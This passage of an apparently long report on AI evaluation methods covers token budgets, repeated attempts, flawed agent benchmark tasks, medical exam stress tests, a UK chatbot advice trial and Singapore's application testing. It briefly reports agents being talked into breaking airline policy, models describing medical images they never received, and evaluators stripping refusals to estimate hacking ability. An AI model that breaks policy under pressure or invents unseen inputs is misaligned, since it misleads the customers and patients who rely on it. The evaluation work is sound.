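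Extra attempts also use tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with splitting it among ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, splitting the budget raised average success only from 67.3% to 70.1%, whereas the formula for ten independent attempts would predict almost 100%. Each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens, however, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether attempts are independent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was much larger, from 41.7% to 60.6%. But on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

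### Upper limit and typical performance

To estimate the upper limit of a model's ability for a regulator, evaluators should use the best scaffold they can build, a large budget and as many attempts as a determined attacker could make and check. They should also remove the model's refusals if an attacker could. A buyer needs to know typical performance, so evaluators should test the product with its own scaffold and safeguards, prompts that the buyer's staff would write and a budget the buyer would pay for. *AI Agents That Matter* makes the related argument that benchmarks have conflated the needs of model developers with those of developers who build applications on the models, so it is hard to tell which agent suits a particular use.

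"Upper limit" is a slightly misleading name, because no test can rule out a higher score with better elicitation. The relevant limit also depends on who is using the model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that high-budget results are informative about well-resourced actors, and low-budget results about misuse by people with less money.

The experiments by McFadyen and colleagues also show how scoring can favour the upper limit of performance. In one condition, models could keep submitting answers without learning whether any was right. A run counted as a success if any answer was correct, even though a user couldn't tell which one it was. When only the first or last answer counted, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest fall was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In another condition, models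 learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic when a programmer can run the code, but not when someone asks an open question that only an expert could check.

A buyer may also care about more than an agent's average accuracy. Princeton University researchers note that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person reviews the agent's work but inadequate when the agent acts alone. Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, staff can learn to handle those tasks themselves.

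### How far a larger budget moves the estimate

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a larger token budget raised its estimates of models' hacking ability. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to find a secret string. AISI reported each model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. The horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

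AISI explains that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents solved about 8% of the challenges only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A government that tracked progress at 2.5 million tokens would therefore overestimate how long it has to prepare.

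Even 14 hours may be too low. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of a similar set of challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. But extra tokens don't help everywhere. Going from the usual budget to a much larger one added almost nothing on HealthBench. It added about 12 points on FrontierMath, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks, it added 0.3 and 1.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on those two benchmarks, but for an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Evaluators often allow up to 7 million tokens on one and 16 million on the other, so their usual budgets may already capture most of that gain.

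Cost is a limit for buyers, though not always for regulators. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending per task can grow only so far before the AI costs too much to be useful. It distinguishes an agent that spends more because it is doing larger jobs from one that spends more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. A 14-hour horizon is useful to a buyer only if 50 million tokens cost less than 14 hours of a specialist's time.

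### Fair comparisons and overfitted prompts

The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on these choices, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate models and agents. The draft has the same three design principles as the guidance from NAAIMES, plus a fourth, "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft treats internet access as an especially important decision because agents may look up the answers. The July guidance from NAAIMES, which builds on the draft, formally excludes agents but says that many of its practices apply to them.

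NAAIMES separates how models produce answers from how evaluators grade them, which makes it easier to keep results comparable while still eliciting good performance. Grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to see the best each model can do. For tracking progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models across the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve of score against budget. That seems the better default for agents, because a single shared budget can make old and new models look closer in capability than they are.

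Tuning a prompt for each model risks overfitting. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. The best prompt will score about 59% by luck alone, nine points above the agent's true success rate. NAAIMES calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It tells evaluators to leave some tasks untouched until the final run, and on those tasks the winning prompt would score about 50%. However, *AI Agents That Matter* found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out tasks and some had none. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can tell a first attempt from the best of 20.

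NAAIMES also says that elicitation matters when the aim is to measure typical performance. A badly formatted prompt that no customer would use makes the score too low for both the buyer and the regulator. The guidance doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough. For budgets, AISI is developing a practical method of raising them until further increases no longer let the model solve harder tasks. Princeton University researchers would go further than NIST on repetition. They say NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want several runs per task to be a basic requirement. Their case is strong for agents that will act without supervision, because a single run can't show whether the agent would succeed again.

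### Rating τ-Bench Airline

Logs can also reveal faults in the tasks themselves, which no change of settings would fix. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks to be flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among these 25. Across the 13 models, average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the other 25.

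Removing flawed tasks roughly doubled the agents' score, with no change in prompts, tools or budgets. The agents reliably solved almost the same number of tasks in both counts, about 10, but the total fell from 50 to 25. Kirgis and colleagues describe the original score as under-elicited by half, but the correction gives a better estimate of what the agents could already do. It doesn't show how much more they could do with better elicitation.

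The logs were more informative about deployment. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. An airline that chose between the two models by the headline score would have missed this difference.

The ratings below apply to τ-Bench Airline as Kirgis and colleagues ran and analysed it, and to the claim that an agent's pass^5 score shows how reliably the agent would serve an airline's customers.

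| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Not reported | Kirgis and colleagues name Sierra as the developer but don't say whether airline staff or customers took part. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met | They name the models, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and pass^5 suits a claim about reliability. But they used one simple scaffold, and an airline would probably build its own. |
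| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Partly met | They report separately how agents handle customers who push for exceptions. This is one kind of pressure, and the tasks come from the usual test set. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Partly met | The agent holds a whole conversation and changes bookings in a database, but a model plays the customer and the airline is fictional. |
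| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Partly met | They argue that persistent customers will be more common in deployment and show which agents would suffer. They don't estimate the effect of replacing the simulated customer with real ones. |

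## Stress-testing medical exam questions with altered data

τ-Bench Airline's persistent customers were already part of its usual test set. Evaluators can learn more by changing a test and seeing whether the score holds. Medical exams suit this well, because leading models now get more than 90% of the ordinary questions right on some of them.

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam that describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 of these questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. The patient's details stayed the same, so a model that works out the answer for itself should notice that the answer is missing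 from the options.

Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with a prompt that encouraged them to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% (63 of 68) | 83.8% (57 of 68) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% (65 of 68) | 79.4% (54 of 68) | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% (60 of 68) | 61.8% (42 of 68) | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6% (63 of 68) | 58.8% (40 of 68) | 33.8 |
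| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3% (58 of 68) | 48.5% (33 of 68) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% (55 of 68) | 42.6% (29 of 68) | 38.2 |

Three of the models are numbered differently in the paper's text than in its table. The rows above follow the text's numbering, which is consistent with the drops reported for GPT-4o and Claude in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

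The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, fell far less than those of the other four. These estimates are rough because they are based on only 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues take the results as a sign that the models depend on familiar answer patterns.

### Image questions without the images

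*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) reports a wider set of stress tests on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions come from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, and pair a short case description with an image such as an X-ray. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. A JAMA score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can read an image.

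Some of these questions can be answered from the text alone, so a high score without the image isn't always suspicious. The team therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. Without the image, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a patient would want, so it scored only 3.4%.

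The answer options seem to have supplied much of the missing information. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%.

In another test, on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They concede that the new images may simply have been harder to read.

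### Repeats with newer models

Newer models still answer questions about images they haven't received. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models such as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would describe a missing medical image and reason from the description.

The missing-answer test has become much easier for leading models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) repeated it on 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong option on 18% of the altered questions, GPT-5.5 on 12%, Grok 4.3 on 11% and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 6%. The models got 4% to 8% of the unaltered questions wrong, so the alteration raised their error rates by 2 to 10 points. Part of the improvement over 2025 may come from the prompt, which warned the models that the right answer might not be listed. The questions also differed from Bedi and colleagues' 68.

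Removing the answer options is a harsher alteration, and it still produces large drops. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) did this and had another model judge whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Across twelve models and 2,576 questions from three benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 24 points, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most, about 40 and 38. On ordinary MedQA questions, the best models scored 94.7%, well above the 87% the paper reports for human experts.

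Because these benchmarks are public, models could have scored highly by memorising the questions. To check this, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, though they may have inferred some of them from distinctive options. With options present, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. But most of each model's correct answers were to questions it couldn't reconstruct. Memorisation may inflate the scores somewhat, but it probably doesn't account for most of the correct answers.

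### The same score with different patients

A score on IID data is an average over one population. It doesn't show what the average would be over another, and a larger test set from the same population only makes the score more precise.

Suppose a hospital tests three models on its past cases, of which 80% are common conditions and 20% are rare ones. All three score 90% overall. Model A gets 95% of the common cases and 70% of the rare ones right, model B gets 90% of both, and model C gets 100% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones. The hospital then opens a referral clinic where 60% of cases are rare. Model A would score 80% there, B 90% and C 70%, even though their overall scores on the past cases were the same.

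The forecast for the clinic comes from a simple formula:

Expected accuracy = Σ (share of group g in the new population × accuracy on group g)

The sum runs over all the groups. For model A, it gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% at the hospital and 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% at the clinic.

The results by subject in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) show how much the mix of subjects can affect a score. A system built on a small language model scored 46.0% overall. It got 37.6% of the dental questions right, which made up 29.4% of the test, and about 49.5% of the others. A hospital with no dental department should therefore expect accuracy of about 49.5%, and a dental practice 37.6%. Such forecasts are unreliable for subjects with few questions, such as psychiatry, where the system scored 60.4% on only 16 questions.

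Reweighting fails when accuracy within a group also changes. The rare cases at a referral clinic may be harder than those at the hospital, because local doctors have already dealt with the easy ones. If model A gets only 55% of the clinic's rare cases right, its overall accuracy will be 71% instead of the forecast 80%. The formula also cannot predict accuracy for a group that was absent from the original test.

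Bedi and colleagues' results are an extreme case. Both versions included the same 68 patients, so the proportions of each disease and age group were identical, and reweighting would have predicted no drop.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals faced this problem before they used language models. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the medical records company Epic released a statistical model that predicted sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

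In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

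A difference in how common sepsis is can't explain a low AUC, because AUC always compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. Part of the gap came from the definition of a correct answer. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert that follows the order may come too late to help.

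Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site, but results still varied enough between sites that they advise each hospital to run its own check. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert at a risk score of 14 and another at 37. By August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

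### Some failures are worse than others

The 2021 figures also show why a model's error count can be misleading. In 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would catch about 23 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms. It would classify 78% of stays correctly, while a system that never raised an alert would classify 93% correctly but miss every case of sepsis.

Software testers have long treated some failures as more serious than others. A misaligned button can wait for the next release, but a fault that deletes patients' records stops the release, however rarely it occurs. For machine learning, Hutchinson and colleagues advise giving each kind of error its own weight where evaluators can compare the harms, and otherwise reporting the kinds separately. For the sepsis model, a hospital would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more case.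 The model is better than having no alerts only if that number is more than about seven, assuming that each correct alert leads to treatment the patient would not otherwise have had.

Software engineers also read their tests and add new ones for failures they expect, whereas machine-learning researchers avoid looking at test data for fear of overfitting. A hospital could use both approaches by letting its staff write and inspect a set of dangerous cases while keeping a separate sample of ordinary cases unseen.

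The exam studies mostly don't measure how serious an error is. On an altered question, one wrong option might be an unnecessary blood test and another a drug that would harm the patient, but each counts as one error.

### Kinds of stress test

Evaluators can choose among at least six kinds of stress test, depending on how they expect deployment to differ from the original test:

- Altered wording. The content stays the same, or nearly so, while the form changes. Shuffling the options made no detectable difference to three of Afrasyab's four models, and GPT-5.5 did 4 points better. Larger changes are harder. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports substantial drops when several options, or none, were correct.
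- Removed information. Real records have gaps. Afrasyab deleted the patient's description from MedQA questions and added an option for insufficient information, and the models still chose a specific answer 10% to 20% of the time.
- Rare groups. Evaluators collect extra cases of uncommon diseases or patients, because a random sample contains too few to measure.
- Later dates. Material from after a model's training can't have been in its training data. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used exam dates and reported training cut-offs to look for leaked questions, and found no evidence of a substantial effect.
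- Other institutions. Four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national exam in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, so a change of country doesn't always hurt. Moving from exams to hospital records is harder. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on exams, but that the best result on a benchmark of real clinical text was 44.8%. The tasks differ as well as the texts, so the change of source explains only part of that gap.
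- Adversarial inputs. Someone, or another AI system, searches for inputs that make the model fail. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, had AI agents rework questions that models had answered correctly, for up to five rounds. The models ended up giving wrong answers to 94% of them.

Like pass@10, the 94% figure requires only one success in several attempts, and this attacker also adapts after each failure. The figure therefore greatly overstates the error rate on ordinary questions.

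### Are altered questions a fair test?

Altering a question can spoil it. Only 68 of Bedi and colleagues' 100 altered questions passed the clinician's check. Exam questions often ask for the best option, so when that option is removed, the second best may be a defensible answer. Afrasyab found a clearer failure on MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical entrance questions. Many of the questions were short enough to answer without their context, so models were often right to answer them after it was removed. The test still counted those answers as failures, and every model's reported failure rate was at least 86%.

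Even a sound alteration may measure something besides medical knowledge. A model can answer an original MedQA question by finding the most plausible option, but to choose "None of the other answers" it must be confident enough to reject all the others, which is harder. Doctors might lose points too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't give them the altered questions. Their results show that the models' scores depend heavily on having the right answer in the list, but they don't show that the models weren't reasoning.

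Removing the options raises a similar problem, because some questions have several good answers without a list to narrow them down. An expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts by Nananukul and Kejriwal's judge model, which is good evidence that it compared answers with the official one correctly. But an answer that differs from the official one could still be medically acceptable.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by having clinicians check every altered item and giving the same items to doctors. They could also add a control in which "None of the other answers" replaces a wrong option and the right answer stays. If a model's score falls as much in this control, the unfamiliar phrase is probably causing the drop.

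Altered questions can be criticized as unnatural, but so can the originals, because patients don't arrive with four possible diagnoses, one of them guaranteed to be correct. An altered exam can therefore show that a model's score relies on help that a clinic won't provide, though it can't predict the model's accuracy there.

### Rating the exam before and after alteration

The ratings below apply to the claim that a model's score on Bedi and colleagues' questions shows how often it would be right about patients in a clinic. The "before" column shows ratings for the score on the original questions as a vendor might quote it, without the rest of the study.

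| Question | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did users and domain experts help to design the evaluation? | Partly met | Partly met | The questions come from a professional exam for doctors, and a clinician checked the altered ones. The study mentions no role for clinicians or patients who would use the system. |
| How did the evaluators prompt and elicit the model? | Partly met | Partly met | The study names the models and the step-by-step prompt. It gave them no document search, which a clinical product might include. |
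| Did they stress-test it on data unlike the usual test set? | Not met | Partly met | The original questions are a sample of the usual benchmark. The altered ones test a single change, with separate results. |
| Did they evaluate a real application? | Not met | Not met | The models answered isolated exam questions, and no patient or clinician used the answers. |
| Did they identify and discuss differences between test and deployment? | Not met | Partly met | The original score comes with no such discussion. Bedi and colleagues argue that unfamiliar cases are common in clinics, but don't estimate how common or how much accuracy would fall. |

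## When the public asks a chatbot for medical advice

In a medical exam question, someone with medical training has already chosen the relevant facts about the patient, whereas a person who feels ill at home has to decide what to mention. In a 2024 poll, one in six American adults said they asked chatbots for health information at least once a month. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults to test how well asking a chatbot for medical advice works.

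Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

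Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant. A response's conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 responses, with no more than two per person.

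The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone at naming conditions. In each chatbot group, no more than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses chose the right one, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

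### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The rate fell about 26 percentage points before participants had anything useful to act on, and at least another 34 points between the conversation and their final answers.

Part of the first loss occurred because people left out information the chatbot needed. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations, and 16 of them began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

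The chatbots made mistakes too. In two conversations, they first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. One chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) to GPT-4o in similar words. It sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency, but GPT-4o may have been responding to that detail. A doctor would have asked the other person how the headache began.

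The second loss occurred when participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random.

These losses limit how much a model's additional medical knowledge could help participants. Suppose a new model always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but the same proportion of correct answers was still lost when participants used it. Their success rate would rise from 34.5% to only about 36%. A model that asked better questions, or made clear which of its suggestions was most likely, could raise the rate much further.

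### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests. They first gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark, about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. Some of these comparisons rest on few questions, with only six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage. Such small samples could hide a weak correlation, but an evaluator who relied on the exam scores would still have greatly overestimated how well users would do.

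In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulation contained a little information about which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients using GPT-4o did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did about 3 points better at choosing a course of action, give or take 2.5. The trial showed no such relationship for naming conditions, but ten scenarios per model were too few to rule out a modest one.

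### Has the gap narrowed?

All three models in the trial are now old. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI cited internal data in responding that its current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the trial, which it has phased out. The improvement is plausible, but the trial's models could already identify most of the relevant conditions, and their users still did badly.

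Several tests from 2026 cover newer systems without any members of the public:

- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Across 960 responses to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians, the product recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.
- *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that such failures partly depend on how the test presents its cases.
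- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.

Google has gone further and tested a chatbot with patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors supervised every conversation. They stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations, but none met the researchers' preset safety criteria for stopping. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with the chatbot, nor does it show what would happen without a doctor watching.

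A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the British one. The registration for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants, a comparison between an AI chatbot and ordinary internet search, and a completion date of July 2025. Its results would be direct evidence on whether the gap persists with another model. The 2026 studies above can't show this because none compares people who have a newer chatbot with people who don't. The gap may well have narrowed, but higher scores for models working alone are poor evidence that it has.

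### Model, system and use

NAAIMES distinguishes a model from the system built around it. Medical advice shows why a third level, how people use the system, also matters. The same chatbot could help a nurse who knows which symptoms to report but mislead a patient who doesn't.

| What is tested | What this level adds | Example | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and a scoring rule | GPT-4o on MedQA | The model can find the right answer when it has the necessary facts |
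| System | The product's instructions, tools, filters and interface | ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases | The product gives suitable advice in response to these messages |
| Use | People who decide what to type and whether to follow the advice, and what happens to them | Google's chatbot with clinic patients | People can use the product safely for this purpose or, with a comparison group, do better with it than without it |

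The comparison group matters a great deal for claims about benefit. In the British trial, most people who used chatbots chose the wrong course of action, but the control group did just as badly. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the chatbots for the wrong choices.

Evaluations of use don't replace the other two kinds. If Bean and colleagues had measured only people's final answers, they couldn't have told whether the models lacked medical knowledge or people failed to obtain it from them. Testing the models alone ruled out a lack of knowledge as the explanation for wrong answers about conditions, but not for wrong answers about the course of action, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time on average.

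The trial also tested the system level only in part. Participants used the models through a plain research interface rather than through products such as ChatGPT, whose own instructions and tools might have changed the advice.

### Testing deployed applications in Singapore

Few organisations can run a trial with over a thousand people before they adopt a tool. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's digital regulator, began a pilot to find out what the rest can do instead. It matched 17 organisations, including a hospital, banks and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers had to examine the whole application as well as its underlying model. Standard benchmarks couldn't show whether a tool answered correctly from an organisation's own documents, and the testers used them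 in only five of the 17 cases, mainly for general risks such as offensive content.

One of the applications came from Changi General Hospital. It reads a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it widely without a person checking every summary.

The test used about 100 anonymised reports from past patients. Medical experts worked with hospital staff to establish the correct facts and recommendation for each one. The testing firm SoftServe compared the application's output with these answers. It also wrote the guidelines as rules in code, to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts the application had extracted.

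The accuracy figures are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes some findings. The application sometimes extracted a fact wrongly and still made the right recommendation, because different facts can lead to the same advice. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these errors, which could lead to wrong advice for another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting them all at once, which gave the hospital a specific improvement to try.

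Deciding how to score a summary also required the experts. The hospital had previously used a general summary score, which may weight every fact equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

A hundred reports are too few to justify removing human checks. Even if the application had made no errors on them, its true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%. The testers concluded that 100 documents couldn't capture the variety of real reports. They also tested only the system, and didn't measure whether doctors would notice a wrong recommendation or whether patients received better follow-up.

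Another application in the pilot, HealthHub's chatbot, was closer to the British trial. It answers the Singaporean public's questions using a government health website. Its testers ran about 500 benchmark cases and 700 synthetic ones. In AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), they reported that synthetic hostile prompts often didn't resemble what users type, and warned that an average safety score of 4.9 out of 5 could hide a critical risk.

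### Are application tests worth the cost?

Application tests are slow and expensive, and the model may have changed by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, after OpenAI had released much stronger models.

But most of that delay came after the experiment. Data collection took less than eight weeks, and paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900. The doctors' and researchers' time would have added much more, but another team could reuse the scenarios and answer key to test a new model. In Singapore, many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and the hospital's took about 30 hours. A hospital can do that much work before it buys a tool and again after a major update.

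Rare failures take many more prompts to find. For a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In an essay in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many would have only a 63% chance of producing one. Small application tests are better at finding common problems than at proving that rare ones are absent.

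Testing in stages can reduce some of the cost and risk. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes a British scheme in which medical AI ran alongside doctors in its intended setting, on real anonymised data, but nobody used its outputs to make decisions about patients. This can expose problems with real records and working routines without endangering anyone. It can't show how doctors would act on the outputs, so the last stage must still be a study of actual use.

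A general-purpose model also has too many uses for its developer to test them all. Organisations that build on the model can share the testing, as in Singapore, since each knows its own use best. But when people take their symptoms straight to a general chatbot, there is no hospital or other organisation in between to share that work. The developer should therefore test at least the uses that could seriously harm many people, which clearly include medical advice.

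A more ambitious reply is that a few well-chosen human trials could calibrate cheaper tests for everything else. Evaluators would run a simulation and a human trial on the same scenarios, measure how their results are related, and then use the simulation alone to forecast the next model's results in a human trial.

The British trial provides data for a first forecast, but the results aren't encouraging. If a new model raised simulated patients' accuracy on the course of action by 20 points, the relationship for GPT-4o suggests that real people's accuracy would rise by about 7 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 12. For naming conditions, the forecast for the same gain ranges from a 7-point fall to a 7-point rise. Even these ranges assume that a relationship found across scenarios also holds across models, which nobody has shown.

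Better simulations might predict how real people fare with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues have published the conversations from their study, so researchers could build simulated patients that leave out the kinds of details real people leave out. They would then have to check the simulation's predictions against a new human trial, and check again when models start to behave differently, for example by asking more questions. Until a simulation has passed such a check, a good result in it justifies running a human trial but can't replace one.

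### Rating the trial

The ratings below apply to the claim that using one of these three chatbots at home wouldn't help the UK public make better decisions about their symptoms. Every rating is "partly met", so the trial gets the same rating on the question about real applications as τ-Bench Airline, where a model played the customer. The trial's evidence is much stronger, though, because it tested 1,298 real people.

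| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
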